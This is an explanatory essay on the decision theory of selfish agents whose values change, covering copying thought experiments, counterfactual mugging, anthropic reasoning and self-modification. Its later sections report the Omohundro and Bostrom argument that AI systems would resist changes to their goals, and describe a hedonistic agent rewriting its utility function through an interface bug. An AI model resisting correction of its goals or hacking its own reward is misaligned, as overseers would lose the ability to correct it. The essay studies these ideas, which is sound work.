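# How a selfish agent should respond to changes in its own values

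## Selfish values and the two ways they can change

An agent has selfish values when it gives its own good more weight than the similar good of others. Most people seem to have such values to some degree. These values cause a difficulty when the agent changes, because "my own good" may then refer to a different person or a different kind of life. The agent has to decide whether to resist the change, undo it or accept it. This is a problem in decision theory, the study of what it is rational to choose given one's beliefs and aims. It overlaps with older philosophical work on personal identity and on prudence, the rational concern for one's own good over one's whole life.

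Copying is the clearest case. Suppose a man who cares only about himself lies down tonight in a machine that makes an exact duplicate of him, including his memories and habits. Tomorrow two men will wake up, each remembering lying down. Tonight he has no obvious reason to prefer one of them to the other, so if he cares about his future at all, he probably cares about both. Tomorrow each will care only about himself and no more about the other than about any stranger. If the man can influence this beforehand, by a contract or by a change to his character that both will inherit, he has to decide what he wants the two of them to care about. He can't decide this just from knowing that he cares only about himself, because that description of his values is not detailed enough.

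### The basic terms

Decision theorists use a utility function to describe what an agent wants. It gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. A traveller might give 10 to arriving by train, 6 to arriving by bus and 0 to not arriving. If the train runs only half the time, choosing it is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 to her, so she does better to take a reliable bus, which is worth 6.

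Some values are indexical, which means that the agent can state them only with words such as "I", "here" or "now". In *Philosophy of language for decision theory 2*, the philosopher Anna Mahtani (2017) gives a low utility to her being hungry, but says she might be indifferent to Anna Mahtani's being hungry if she did not know who Anna Mahtani was. Replacing "I" with her name changes the value. For the same reason, two exact copies of an agent can hold the same indexical value and still be in conflict. If each wants the last seat in the lifeboat for himself, they want different things.

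Self-modification is an agent's deliberate change of its own values, decision rule or other workings. For example, a program might rewrite part of its code, or a person might take a drug that removes a craving. Agents in the real world can do this because they are themselves physical systems made of modifiable parts, as the survey *Embedded Agency* (2019) puts it.

Precommitment is a milder measure, in which the agent binds its later self to a choice even if that self would then prefer another. Agents usually do this because they foresee a change of mind. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, illustrates this with people who discount a reward in proportion to its delay, so that $100 in one week is worth as much to them as $200 in two weeks. Dividing each sum by its delay in weeks gives its value to them. A year ahead, $100 in 52 weeks is worth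 about 1.9 and $200 in 53 weeks about 3.8, so they prefer to wait for the $200. Two days before the first payment, the values are 350 and about 156, so they take the $100. If they could sign a binding instruction a year ahead to wait for the $200, they would.

An agent is reflectively consistent if, by its own standards, it would not choose to replace its values or its decision rule. The impatient man just described is not reflectively consistent, because for most of the year he would prefer a different discounting rule. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, defines dynamic consistency as the principle that the plans an agent could rationally settle on in advance are exactly those it could rationally carry out. The two properties are related because an agent that expects to abandon a good plan has a motive to change itself.

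An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best expected causal effects, given what she now knows. An agent following updateless decision theory (UDT) follows the policy that looked best before she observed anything, whatever she has observed since. In the LessWrong entry's example, Alice announces that she will take revenge at her own expense if Bob steals from her, and Bob steals. Suppose she loses 10 from the theft and would lose another 30 by taking revenge. A CDT agent would let the matter go, because the theft has already happened and revenge would only add to her loss. A UDT agent would compare the policies as they looked before the theft. If Bob is certain to steal from someone who lets thefts go, Alice loses 10 under that policy. If he steals only one time in twenty from someone who takes revenge, she loses (10 + 30) ÷ 20 = 2 on average under the vengeful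 policy, so a UDT agent would take revenge even after Bob has stolen. A CDT agent who could visibly bind herself before Bob decided would choose the same policy. She therefore has a reason to stop being a CDT agent, or at least to commit herself in advance, whereas a UDT agent behaves as though she had already made every such commitment.

### Three designs for a selfish agent

Wei Dai set out the idea behind UDT in 2009. In *Where do selfish values come from?* (Dai, 2011), he asked how anyone could build a selfish agent at all. He thought building selfish AI systems would probably be a bad idea, but he wanted to understand people. If evolution made humans partly selfish, he reasoned, some decision procedure must implement that selfishness, and identifying it may help show what human values are or ought to be. He found three candidates in the theory of the time.

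In the perceptual design, the agent has a utility function over its own stream of experiences or inputs. *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, another LessWrong post, gives pleasure minus pain as an example and notes that the number of living humans could not be one. Dai's example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, which chooses the acts it expects to bring the most reward, and receives that reward as one of its inputs. Such an agent needs no description of itself. It is selfish because the only pleasures and pains that reach it are its own, and one reader of Dai's post thought this was enough to explain why people are selfish. The design has a drawback even before anyone copies the agent, since it leaves out everything the agent cannot perceive. Another reader remarked that he could care about the number of ducks in a pond near his childhood home, and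 that if he cared only about how many ducks he believed were there, he might as well drug himself.

In the fixed design, the agent has an unchanging utility function over whole histories of the world. When creating the agent, the designer makes it selfish by writing into the function a description detailed enough to pick out one individual. The agent then ranks histories by how well they go for whoever fits the description.

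The narrowing design also has a utility function over histories of the world, but each observation the agent makes alters the function. The agent starts out caring about everyone. Whenever it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation. In symbols, if o₁, …, oₜ are its observations up to time t, it gives a history h the value

Uₜ(h) = the sum, over every individual in h who has also observed o₁, …, oₜ, of how well that individual's life goes.

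Suppose the copied man's two duplicates will wake in different rooms, one red and one blue. Until they open their eyes, they have made the same observations, so each counts in the other's utility function. When one opens his eyes and sees red, the man in the blue room drops out of his utility function. The same thing happens in ordinary life without any copying. No two people share the same observations for long, so an agent that began by caring about everybody soon cares about nobody else.

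Dai says that neither the perceptual design nor the narrowing design is reflectively consistent, because agents of both kinds refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. In this thought experiment, an agent that has lost a coin toss is asked to give up a small sum that it would earlier have agreed to risk for a large one. The fixed design is reflectively consistent, but he thinks it cannot describe humans, because people are not born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains. The perceptual and narrowing designs might explain human selfishness, but an agent with either design would want to get rid of that design. Dai allows that people may have begun as agents of one of these two kinds and since turned themselves into agents of the fixed kind.

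One reader's comment blurs the boundary between the narrowing and the fixed design. He proposed treating selfishness as a goal that the agent only partly knows. The agent aims to benefit some individual but is not yet sure which one, and each observation rules out candidates. On this reading, when the agent opens its eyes in the red room, its beliefs change but its values don't, and it would not want to freeze its present estimate of whom it serves. The reader conceded that this was more or less the fixed design again. But his proposal shows that a theory of selfishness has to decide whether finding out who one is adds to one's knowledge or changes one's aims.

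Dai returned to the subject twelve years later in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023). He listed the inconsistency of indexical values first among several open problems, and wrote that UDT deals with it only by assuming that the agent has no such values. His original statement of the theory, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), already makes this assumption. There he treated the universe as a program, or one of several possible programs, that includes the agent's decision procedure. The utility function takes a list of complete execution histories, one for each program, and returns a number. Such a list can include the fact that the man in the red room is in pain, but not the further fact that I am that man. An agent with ordinary human selfishness therefore has to translate its values before UDT can use them, and the translation may lose the part that made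 them selfish. Someone replying to Dai's list pointed out that this does not prove the task impossible, but that nobody had found a source of indexical value that was both reflectively consistent and believable as an account of people.

### What "selfish" means

Vladimir Nesov, who had devised counterfactual mugging, objected to the way Dai set up the problem. He suspected that by "selfish" Dai meant something like "not updateless", or indifferent to how things would have gone had events turned out otherwise. He suggested that the word usually means something closer to caring about the welfare of one particular individual, including that individual as he would have been in other circumstances. A reflectively consistent agent can have such values, because its utility function can rank histories of the world by how well one particular woman fares. The agent could be the woman herself or a machine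 built to look after her.

Dai replied that by selfishness he instead meant the apparent fact that each human cares about himself more than about others. He thought this needed explaining because no one's brain can contain a description of that particular person at birth. He proposed the failure to be updateless as an explanation of selfishness, not as a definition. When another reader pressed him, he said he meant caring about a particular individual who happens to be oneself, not just caring about a particular individual.

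Nesov still could not see the difference. He thought an agent could point to itself without any description, much as an address in a computer's memory picks out the right data if it stays on the same computer.

Nesov showed that a consistent form of self-concern exists, which counts against the claim that selfish values are inherently incoherent. But his example relies on the fixed design, and Dai asked about agents that don't start with it. Pointing does not obviously help those agents, because a machine that copies an agent also copies its pointer, and the two pointers then refer to different people. The man on his way to the copying machine may come to wish he had values of Nesov's kind, but he would still have to decide whom those values should name.

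### A change in whom, and a change in what

So far, every change has been in *whom* the agent cares about, and has happened after copying or when the agent learns which of several people it is. Selfish agents also change in *what* they want for themselves. A woman of twenty-five wants above all to become a concert pianist. At fifty she has lost interest in performing and wants a quiet house and a garden. She has never been copied or unsure of who she is, yet a plan that suited what she wanted for herself at twenty-five may poorly suit what she wants now.

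A formula keeps the two apart. Suppose that an agent values a history h by a weighted sum,

U(h) = w₁g₁(h) + w₂g₂(h) + … ,

where gᵢ(h) measures how well things go for person i, by whatever standard the agent applies, and wᵢ is how much the agent cares about that person. A change in whom the agent cares about alters the weights. The man tonight gives equal weight to both of the people who will wake, and tomorrow the one in the red room gives all the weight to himself. A change in what the agent wants leaves the weights alone and alters the function g for the agent's own case. The pianist has not stopped caring about herself, but she now has a different measure of how well her life is going.

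Arguments about one kind of change do not automatically hold for the other. Dai's three designs concern the weights, and none involves new tastes or ideals. The perceptual design uses the same measure of experience throughout, and the narrowing design changes only the list of people who count. His charge of inconsistency therefore does not apply to the pianist without further argument.

Her situation differs from the copied man's in other ways. He can say tonight exactly what each of the two men will want tomorrow, because the change follows from the form of his values, whereas she could not have worked out from anything she wanted at twenty-five that she would come to care about the garden. The two copies also agree completely about what a good life is and disagree only over who should have it, so they would at least have a shared measure of what each gains from a bargain. And because they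 exist at the same time, they can bargain directly, while the young pianist can bind her older self but can't negotiate with her.

Some cases fall in between. A person sets an alarm in the evening because an early start seems worth it, and in the morning prefers another ten minutes in bed. If he discounts by delay, his rule ("what comes soonest counts most") has stayed the same all night, and his preference has changed only because "now" refers to a later moment. The conflict between his evening and morning selves is then indexical, and its structure is close to that of the conflict between copies.

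Vanessa Kosoy drew this comparison in reply to Dai's 2023 list. She argued that precommitting to care about one's copies is always sensible, that failing to do so is a failure of rationality just as steep discounting is, and that rational agents should be able to settle both kinds of disagreement through a form of internal negotiation. The comparison is persuasive when an unchanging rule generates the conflict, because the agent can foresee the whole dispute and dislike it from the start. It is much less persuasive in the pianist's case. At fifty, she thinks her younger self's ambitions were wrong, or simply that they are over, rather than regarding them as her own view from a different position.

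The two kinds of change can also happen together. A year after the copying, the man from the red room may have taken up religion and the man from the blue room gambling. They will then disagree about what is good as well as about whose good matters. If someone's ideals change deeply enough, people may doubt whether the later person is the same one, and a change in what is considered good would then have become a change in whose good matters.

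### The possible responses

Dai describes an artificial agent that would use its decision theory to judge that same decision theory, and would modify itself if it found a fault. People instead judge themselves by something that Dai calls "normativity" or "philosophy" and finds mysterious, so they can consider actions that their present values would not recommend.

An agent facing a change in its values can lock in its current ones, by self-modification or precommitment, so that nothing it later observes or undergoes will alter them. It can return to values it held earlier if it thinks the change was a mistake. It can keep its values and adopt a different decision theory, so that its earlier and later selves act on the same policy. Or it can let the change happen and give the interests of its later selves some weight in its present choices. Dai considered locking in current values, returning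 to earlier ones, and keeping a decision theory that looks irrational. He thought people might defend the last option by saying that they value having a way of deciding that isn't too alien. He wrote that he did not know which option to choose.

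## Why a selfish agent has reason to change itself

An agent that rewrites its own values may make a mistake it can't undo, so it needs a reason to take that risk. Usually, like the impatient man, it foresees a later choice that it already wants to go differently. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) describe this as a failure of trust. They treat an agent and its later self as two parties, and the earlier one trusts the later one if it would not modify the later one given the chance. A selfish agent can lack this trust even when it knows exactly what its later self will believe and want.

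### One unit for me or two for my copy

A reader of *Where do selfish values come from?* commented that counterfactual mugging seems to have no right answer, and asked whether it was the only objection to the perceptual design. Dai replied with a simple example that he thought easier to accept. A machine is about to copy an egoist. Afterwards, one of the two copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for himself and two units for the other copy.

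Beforehand, the egoist does not know whether he will be the one who chooses. If he thinks he has an equal chance of being either copy, he expects

keeping: ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5

giving: ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1

so he wants the chooser to give. But by the time the choice arrives, the chooser knows who he is. Keeping is worth 1 to him and giving is worth nothing, so he keeps. The egoist can see this coming, and he would sacrifice up to half a unit of expected pleasure tonight for a change to his character that made the chooser give. Dai concluded that the egoist would want to turn himself into some other kind of agent.

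Some people doubt that it makes sense to ask which of the two copies one will be, but the example works without that question. An egoist who regards both copies as equally good continuations of himself can add up their pleasures, and keeping produces one unit while giving produces two. He may favour giving even if he cares more about the chooser. If he gives the chooser a weight of q and the other copy a weight of 1 − q, keeping is worth q and giving is worth 2(1 − q). He therefore favours giving as long as q is below ⅔, which means that he cares less than twice as much about the chooser as about the other copy.

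The conflict would be easier to resolve if both copies faced the same choice. Each would get one unit if both kept and two if both gave. Since they are identical and will presumably decide alike, each might reason that if he gives, he will also receive. In Dai's example only one copy chooses, so he can't count on a matching decision. The other copy could still promise to hand back part of his gain in exchange. But once the chooser has given, the other copy, being selfish, has no reason to keep the promise unless something forces him to, and only the egoist could arrange that in advance.

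### A lottery ticket in Room 1

The copying case involves no uncertainty about the world, because everyone knows there will be two copies. Dai also raised a puzzle in which the agent is unsure both who she is and what the world is like. Stuart Armstrong tried to answer it in *Anthropic Decision Theory IV* (2011), a post about how to act when one does not know which of several people one is.

A machine tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the machine creates one woman, in Room 1. If it lands tails, the machine creates two identical women, one in Room 1 and one in Room 2. Each wakes up knowing how the machine works, but not how the coin landed or which room she is in. A seller then goes to Room 1, tells the woman there where she is, and offers her a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. She had no earlier self who could have planned for her before the toss, which matters to some decision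 theories, but she can make a plan before the seller arrives.

Suppose she considers committing herself to buy at a price of x dollars if she turns out to be in Room 1. If the coin landed heads, she is certainly there and gains 1 − x. If it landed tails, she has a one in two chance of being in Room 2, where nobody offers her anything, so on average she loses only x/2. The commitment is worth

½(1 − x) + ½(−x/2) = ½ − ¾x,

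which is positive for any price below ⅔ of a dollar.

Then she learns that she is in Room 1. In Armstrong's view the chance of heads is still ½, but the news has changed her utility as well as her information. Until now, her utility if the coin landed tails was the average of what the two women would get. Now it is entirely what the woman in Room 1 gets, and that woman pays the full price. Buying is therefore worth

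½(1 − x) + ½(−x) = ½ − x,

which is positive only below ½.

At a price of 60 cents, she would gladly make the commitment before the news, because she expects ½ × 40 − ½ × 30 = 5 cents from it. After the news, she would like to get out of the purchase, because she expects ½ × 40 − ½ × 60 = −10 cents from it.

Armstrong notes that if she breaks her commitments, other people may be able to turn her into a money pump by offering her a series of trades that she accepts one by one but that together lose her money whatever happens. For example, before she knows her room, a dealer charges her one cent for a contract under which she will buy the ticket for 60 cents if she is in Room 1. She thinks the contract is worth five cents, so she accepts. In Room 1 she pays the 60 cents for a ticket that she now values at 50, so she agrees when the dealer offers to buy it back for 55. She loses six cents if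 she is in Room 1 and one cent if she is in Room 2, however the coin landed. If she foresaw the resale, she would turn down the contract. But she would then miss a purchase that she considers good, so she would have a reason to pay for a way to stop herself from reselling.

### Whether the news changes her values or her beliefs

All of this assumes that the chance of heads stays at ½ when she learns her room. Philosophers disagree about how an observer should reason from the fact that she exists and is in a particular place. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) describes the two most popular answers. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), she gives each possible world its ordinary probability, then reasons as if she had been picked at random from the observers who exist in that world. (Strictly, the pick is from a "reference class", the group of observers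 she counts herself among, which here can be whoever the machine creates.) Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she reasons as if she had been picked at random from all the observers who, for all she knows, might exist.

The assumptions give the woman in the machine different probabilities, and so different prices for the ticket.

| | Self-sampling | Self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, and she is in Room 1 | ½ | ⅓ |
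| Tails, and she is in Room 1 | ¼ | ⅓ |
| Tails, and she is in Room 2 | ¼ | ⅓ |
| Chance of heads once she knows she is in Room 1 | ⅔ | ½ |
| Price below which she would commit, before the news | ⅔ | ½ |
| Price below which she would buy, after the news | ⅔ | ½ |

Under self-sampling, finding herself in Room 1 is evidence for heads, because heads guaranteed that she would be there, while tails gave her only an even chance. The probability of heads rises to ½ ÷ (½ + ¼) = ⅔. At a price of 60 cents, she now expects to gain ⅔ × 40 − ⅓ × 60, or about 6.7 cents, from buying the ticket. The mismatch is gone, because she now wants to buy the ticket as she committed to do. Under self-indication, she gives heads a probability of only ⅓ from the start, because two of the three women she might be exist only if the coin landed tails. She would not have committed to paying 60 cents, and she refuses to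 pay it afterwards.

An agent who keeps to either assumption throughout is therefore consistent. Armstrong's figures, however, amount to planning with the self-sampling odds and buying with the self-indication odds. Before the news, "heads and Room 1" counts twice as much as "tails and Room 1", and afterwards the two count equally. He attributes this change to the agent's utility. No choice she makes could prove him wrong, because caring twice as much about an outcome affects a decision in the same way as thinking it twice as likely.

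Armstrong leaves the coin's odds alone because he thinks probability is the wrong tool for questions about who one is. In the 2017 paper, he argues that agents with different probabilities can make the same choices if they also differ over whether to treat their copies' decisions as tied to their own. He prefers to work out the right decision directly, using only the ordinary odds of the coin and a full account of what the agent cares about.

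Dai's reply to the 2011 post makes this hard to accept for selfish agents. Suppose an experimenter tosses a fair coin, tells 99 out of 100 people how it landed, and tells the remaining one the opposite. You are one of the 100, and you hear "heads". Most people would pay anything up to 99 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, because 99 people in 100 hear the truth. But suppose an agent keeps the odds at ½ and narrows her concern to the people she might still be, those who heard "heads". If the ticket costs x dollars, these people gain 1 − x on average by buying it if the coin landed heads, and the only such person loses x if it landed tails. The agent weighs the two worlds equally, so she will pay no more than 50 cents, as though the experimenter had told her nothing. Dai pointed out that she would ignore all evidence of this kind unless it excluded a whole possible world. She would therefore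 never learn anything in an infinite universe, where everything that can happen happens to somebody.

Armstrong first answered that an agent who averages over all 100 people would pay up to 99 cents. That is true, but a selfish agent doesn't calculate this way. When Dai explained the narrowing, he suggested that the agent would have to use the fact that hearing "heads" is much more likely if the coin landed heads. This seems right, but if the agent reasons the same way about Room 1, the chance of heads rises to ⅔ and the mismatch Dai had found disappears. The ticket is therefore weak evidence that selfish agents have a reason to change themselves, because an agent who treats the news as ordinary evidence about the coin has no mismatch to fix.

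Dai himself leaned towards approaches closer to self-indication. He added that he still did not know how to deal with copying or death.

### Counterfactual mugging

The third case involves no copies. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) describes Omega, a being who can predict people's decisions perfectly and is known to be honest. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 on tails. Omega explains all this to you and tells you that the coin landed tails.

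Before the toss, being someone who would pay has an expected value of ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950, and being someone who would refuse has an expected value of zero. After the toss, paying only costs you $100. Nesov observes that if you had known about the game in advance, you could have signed a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if you refused. But you hear of the game only after the coin has landed, so you would need to have already been someone who would pay.

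Readers of the post disagreed about whether to pay. One who favoured paying asked the others to imagine that the coin had landed heads. Omega apologises and says that you would have received $10,000, but it predicted that you would have refused to pay on tails. You would then wish that you had been someone who pays, and before the toss, heads is as likely as tails. A sceptic answered that the toss is over, the game will not be repeated, and paying now cannot get you the $10,000. He is right about the effects of paying. But a selfish agent can want, a week beforehand, to be someone who would pay anyway, even if it would agree with the sceptic completely when asked to pay.

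Another reader gave a more everyday version. A company is selling raffle tickets for $100 each, with a prize of $10,000. Only two tickets remain, and one of them must win. You are out, so a friend buys one for you, and it loses. Many people would feel that they owed him the $100, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. The story makes paying seem more natural, but it also adds considerations that Nesov excluded, because you will see your friend again and want him to do you similar favours in future.

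The reason to become someone who pays also depends on which beings the agent expects to meet. A different reader imagined a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would *not* have paid Omega. Suppose an agent will meet exactly one of the two, and p is the chance that it meets No-mega. With Nesov's sums, being someone who pays is worth $4,950(1 − p) and being someone who refuses is worth $10,000p, so paying is the better policy only if p is below about 0.33. An agent that knows it will face Omega and has no reason to expect No-mega still has reason to become someone who pays, but that reason does not hold in every world an agent might live in.

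Dai's claim that the perceptual design refuses to pay is easy to confirm for a simplified version of AIXI. A reader gave it only two possible environments, heads and tails, each with a probability of ½. When it learns that the coin landed tails, the probability of the heads environment drops to zero and paying looks like a pure loss. Nesov was less sure about the real AIXI. It reasons about programs that might be producing its inputs, not directly about a coin, so whether it pays would depend on which programs fitted the whole of Omega's explanation. The narrowing design is a clearer case, because nobody in the heads history has observed tails.

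### Where the inconsistency lies

An agent can compare its plans with its later choices by splitting the value of a plan into two parts. Let o be what the agent will observe and a what it plans to do when it observes o. The plan is worth

V(a) = P(o) × (value of a if o happens) + P(not o) × (value of a if o does not happen).

When the time comes to act, the agent has observed o and cares only about the value in the first pair of brackets. Dropping the rest can change which act looks best only if a affects the rest, and in that case the agent may choose a different act from the one it planned. Demski and colleagues state that an agent following updateless decision theory behaves just as if it had updated on its observation whenever its choice has a negligible effect on what happens in the other branches and on how probable each branch is.

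The table applies this to the three cases by comparing the act that looked best in advance with its alternative. For the ticket, it uses the self-sampling odds.

| Act | Gain where the agent finds itself | Gain in what it has ruled out | Total in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving two units instead of keeping one | ½ × (−1) = −0.5 | ½ × 2 = +1 | +0.5 |
| Buying the Room 1 ticket at $0.60 | ¾ × $0.067 = +$0.05 | 0 | +$0.05 |
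| Paying Omega | ½ × (−$100) = −$50 | ½ × $10,000 = +$5,000 | +$4,950 |

Buying the ticket affects only the buyer. If the agent is in Room 2, what she would have done in Room 1 makes no difference to her, so she only has to use the same odds before and after. In the other two cases, the whole benefit either goes to someone the agent has learned he is not or depends on a coin toss that went the other way. No choice between self-sampling and self-indication will help, because the chooser is certain that he is the chooser, and the person facing Omega is certain that the coin landed tails. Their beliefs are correct, and they would still disagree with their earlier plans.

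The inconsistency arises because the agent's concern shrinks along with his uncertainty, while his choice still affects what he no longer cares about. Learning alone doesn't cause it. A man who still cared about both copies after the machine had done its work would know which of them he was, and would give the two units anyway.

Dai's copying case is better evidence about selfishness in particular than the Omega case. An agent that wanted the money only for some impersonal cause would also refuse Omega if it considered only the consequences that were still possible, so its problem would be its decision rule. The other copy is also a real person who will have two units of pleasure or none, whereas the person who wins $10,000 may not exist anywhere. One of Dai's readers sharpened this difference by supposing that Omega decides by a remote digit of pi instead of a coin. No possible world contains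 a different digit, so no version of the agent ever collects the prize, yet an agent that had not yet worked out the digit would do well to commit itself to paying. Someone could reasonably find that too strange to act on and still agree that the egoist has a reason to change before he is copied.

A variant of the mugging in *Understanding Trust* shows exactly how the condition works. Omega lets the agent watch some practice tosses of a coin of unknown bias, then tosses it again. If the coin lands on one side, Omega asks for $10. If it lands on the other, Omega gives a reward of up to $100 that depends on the agent's willingness to pay. Let h be the agent's estimate, after the practice tosses, of the chance that Omega will ask for money. If Omega bases the reward only on what the agent would do after this particular run of practice tosses, paying is worth 100(1 − h) − 10h, so the agent should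 pay if h is below 10/11. If Omega bases the reward on what the agent would do after every possible run, weighted by probability, the agent should pay whatever it has seen, because the coin is fair on average. The agent has the same evidence in both versions, but in the second, paying after one run raises the reward it would get after the others.

Agents who are less certain of their situation than Nesov supposed may be able to avoid the problem posed by counterfactual mugging. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, start from Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box if it expects you to take only that box and leave a second one. If the predictor makes its forecast by simulating you, you might be the simulation. Taking only the closed box would then cause the predictor to fill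 it, so even causal decision theory could recommend that choice. They extend the idea to similar problems and prove that, under certain conditions, the policy that looked best in advance is among those causal decision theory then allows.

In Omega's case, this would mean that an agent who sees tails may be a simulation that Omega is running, after the coin landed heads, to find out whether the real person would pay. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated, the expected value of paying is again ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950. But the $10,000 would go to the person outside the simulation. So believing that it might be simulated would give a selfish agent no more reason to pay than Dai's chooser has to give, unless its values counted that person as itself.

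### Whether the agent might want to stay selfish

An agent could accept all of this and still decline to change. It might value being selfish for its own sake, or think the world is better for having selfish agents in it. Or it might be generous to its later selves, wanting each to be free to pursue its own wishes rather than serve the agent's present ones. An egoist of this kind expects the chooser to keep the unit and approves of that, so it sees no reason to change itself.

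He wants each copy to care only about itself. That wish doesn't follow from any view about how well things should go for the two of them. If he ranks outcomes by the copies' pleasures, weighted equally, he wants the chooser to give. To want the chooser to keep, he has to care more about how the chooser decides than about all the pleasure at stake. That preference is coherent, but it is about how agents work, and he started with a preference about what happens to him.

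Satisfying this preference can also mean giving up a lot of pleasure. Suppose the agent values having a chooser who decides selfishly as much as s units of pleasure. Leaving the chooser alone is then worth 0.5 + s and changing him is worth 1, so the agent leaves him alone only if s is more than 0.5. If the choice were between 1,000 units for the chooser and 2,000 for the other copy, s would have to be more than 500. Unless the agent's attachment to selfishness has no upper limit, he will want to change himself once the stakes are high enough. At low stakes he may well not bother, especially if the change takes effort and such choices are rare.

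An egoist's wish for his later selves to be free is more familiar, since parents often want their grown children to make their own decisions and put up with some bad ones. But the copies' interests compete. If the egoist leaves the chooser free, the chooser gains one unit and the other copy loses two, and the egoist has just as much reason to be generous to the other copy.

Armstrong also questions whether "staying selfish" names a single policy. He returns to the coin that creates one woman or two, and supposes that each woman who wakes can pay £x for a coupon worth £1 if the coin landed tails. Heads creates either Sleeping Beauty or Snow White, with a chance of ¼ for each, and tails creates both. If Sleeping Beauty is selfish about her physical self, she is indifferent to a world in which only Snow White exists. Buying the coupon is then worth ¼(−x) + ½(1 − x) to her, so she buys at any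 price below £⅔. If she is selfish in a psychological sense, she cares about whichever woman exists in the heads world, since that woman has exactly her mind. Buying is then worth ½(−x) + ½(1 − x), so she buys only below £½. Armstrong derives the same two prices for different kinds of altruist. He concludes that selfishness is not a stable concept, and that agents who can change their definition of it will have a motive to do so. An egoist who wanted to protect his selfishness would first have to choose one of these definitions, and his selfishness alone does not determine which.

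## Locking present values in place

An agent that judges the future by its present values has a simple reason to keep them. Its later aims will partly determine what happens, and if they differ from its present aims, its later self will probably serve the present ones less well.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) concluded from this kind of reasoning that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), in which he presented the paper, describes an agent that loves books. If an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them, it will work against its old goal rather than just neglect it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a milder change, in which someone tries to make a chess robot care about checkers as well. The robot resists because it would then play less chess.

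*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls this motive "goal-content integrity" and limits it to final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. So the chess robot will still drop an opening that keeps losing. It protects its love of chess only because a robot that loves chess will play more of it, which doesn't require any special attachment to its own values.

### When present values favour a change

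Bostrom allows four kinds of exception. The first arises when others can see an agent's goals. If others won't trade with an agent because they don't trust it to keep its word, it may gain by making it a final goal to honour its commitments and letting them check that it has this goal. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a harsher version, in which an agent comes to value taking revenge even when doing so harms itself, then reveals this to deter attackers.

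Others may also want the agent to have different goals, and may pay or threaten it to change them. Omohundro imagines a system so poor that it accepts money to start promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system that lets the victors alter its goals because they would otherwise destroy it. A defeated chess robot should accept such an alteration if it could still play half as much chess afterward, since it would play none if destroyed. Another exception is that an agent may delete a part of its utility function that takes up a lot of memory and will almost certainly never affect a decision.

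In all these cases the agent uses its present values to decide whether to change them. So an agent should not always make its values physically unalterable, because it might then have to turn down a deal that is good by those values.

Bostrom's remaining exception is an agent that has preferences about its own goals. For example, it might want to become compassionate, and not just to see more compassionate acts done. Its present values then give it a reason to replace them.

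### Three ways to value a future self

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved that Omohundro's argument holds for some ways of calculating the value of the future and fails for others.

In their model, an agent does two things at each step t. It acts on the world, and it chooses the utility function uₜ₊₁ that it will have at the next step, which may be the one it already has. It then receives an observation. Let hₖ be everything it has done to the world and observed up to step k, leaving out its changes to itself. Every utility function gives each such history a number between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, which is less than 1, makes later steps count for less. The agent can value an action in any of three ways:

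hedonistic: Eᵢ[uₜ₊₁(hₜ) + γuₜ₊₂(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ₊₃(hₜ₊₂) + …]

ignorant: Eᵢ[uₜ(hₜ) + γuₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + …]

realistic: Eᵣ[uₜ(hₜ) + γuₜ(hₜ₊₁) + γ²uₜ(hₜ₊₂) + …]

E stands for the expected value, and its subscript shows how the agent predicts its own behaviour. With Eᵢ, the agent assumes it will stick to its present plan even if it changes its goals. With Eᵣ, it expects to act on its new goals if it changes them. The hedonistic agent scores each step by the utility function it will have chosen by then, while the ignorant and realistic agents score every step by the one they have now.

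Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Because of a bug in the interface, typing a certain command replaces the agent's utility function with one that always returns 1. For a hedonistic agent, using the command is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9. This is the highest value possible, so the agent can't do better by playing good chess, even if it predicts its later behaviour correctly.

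The ignorant agent is indifferent to using the command because it expects to play the same moves either way, so it may wreck its own goals by accident. The realistic agent leaves the command alone because it foresees that its future self would have nothing to gain from winning and would play worse, and it judges that play by its present utility function.

By the theorem, if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are optimal by its original utility function. The proof shows that this optimality carries over from each policy to the next. If the agent picked a successor that would act badly after some observation, it would lose expected value, because every observation in the model has some chance of occurring. An optimal policy therefore wouldn't pick that successor. The agent may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for example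 to run faster. Bill Hibbard had earlier proved only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, whereas this theorem covers all optimal policies.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do to it, and it covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to. It also assumes that neither the agent's observations nor its utilities depend on the modifications themselves, which excludes several of Bostrom's exceptions. For example, the agent's observations depend on its modifications if a rival can read its goals and react to them, and its utility depends on them if it wants to be compassionate.

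Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its first utility function, so they call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well. A designer who chose that function has good reason to use this measure. But a selfish agent is trying to do well for itself, and it can reasonably wonder whether the values it happens to have now are the right measure of that.

### Wanting things and wanting to be satisfied

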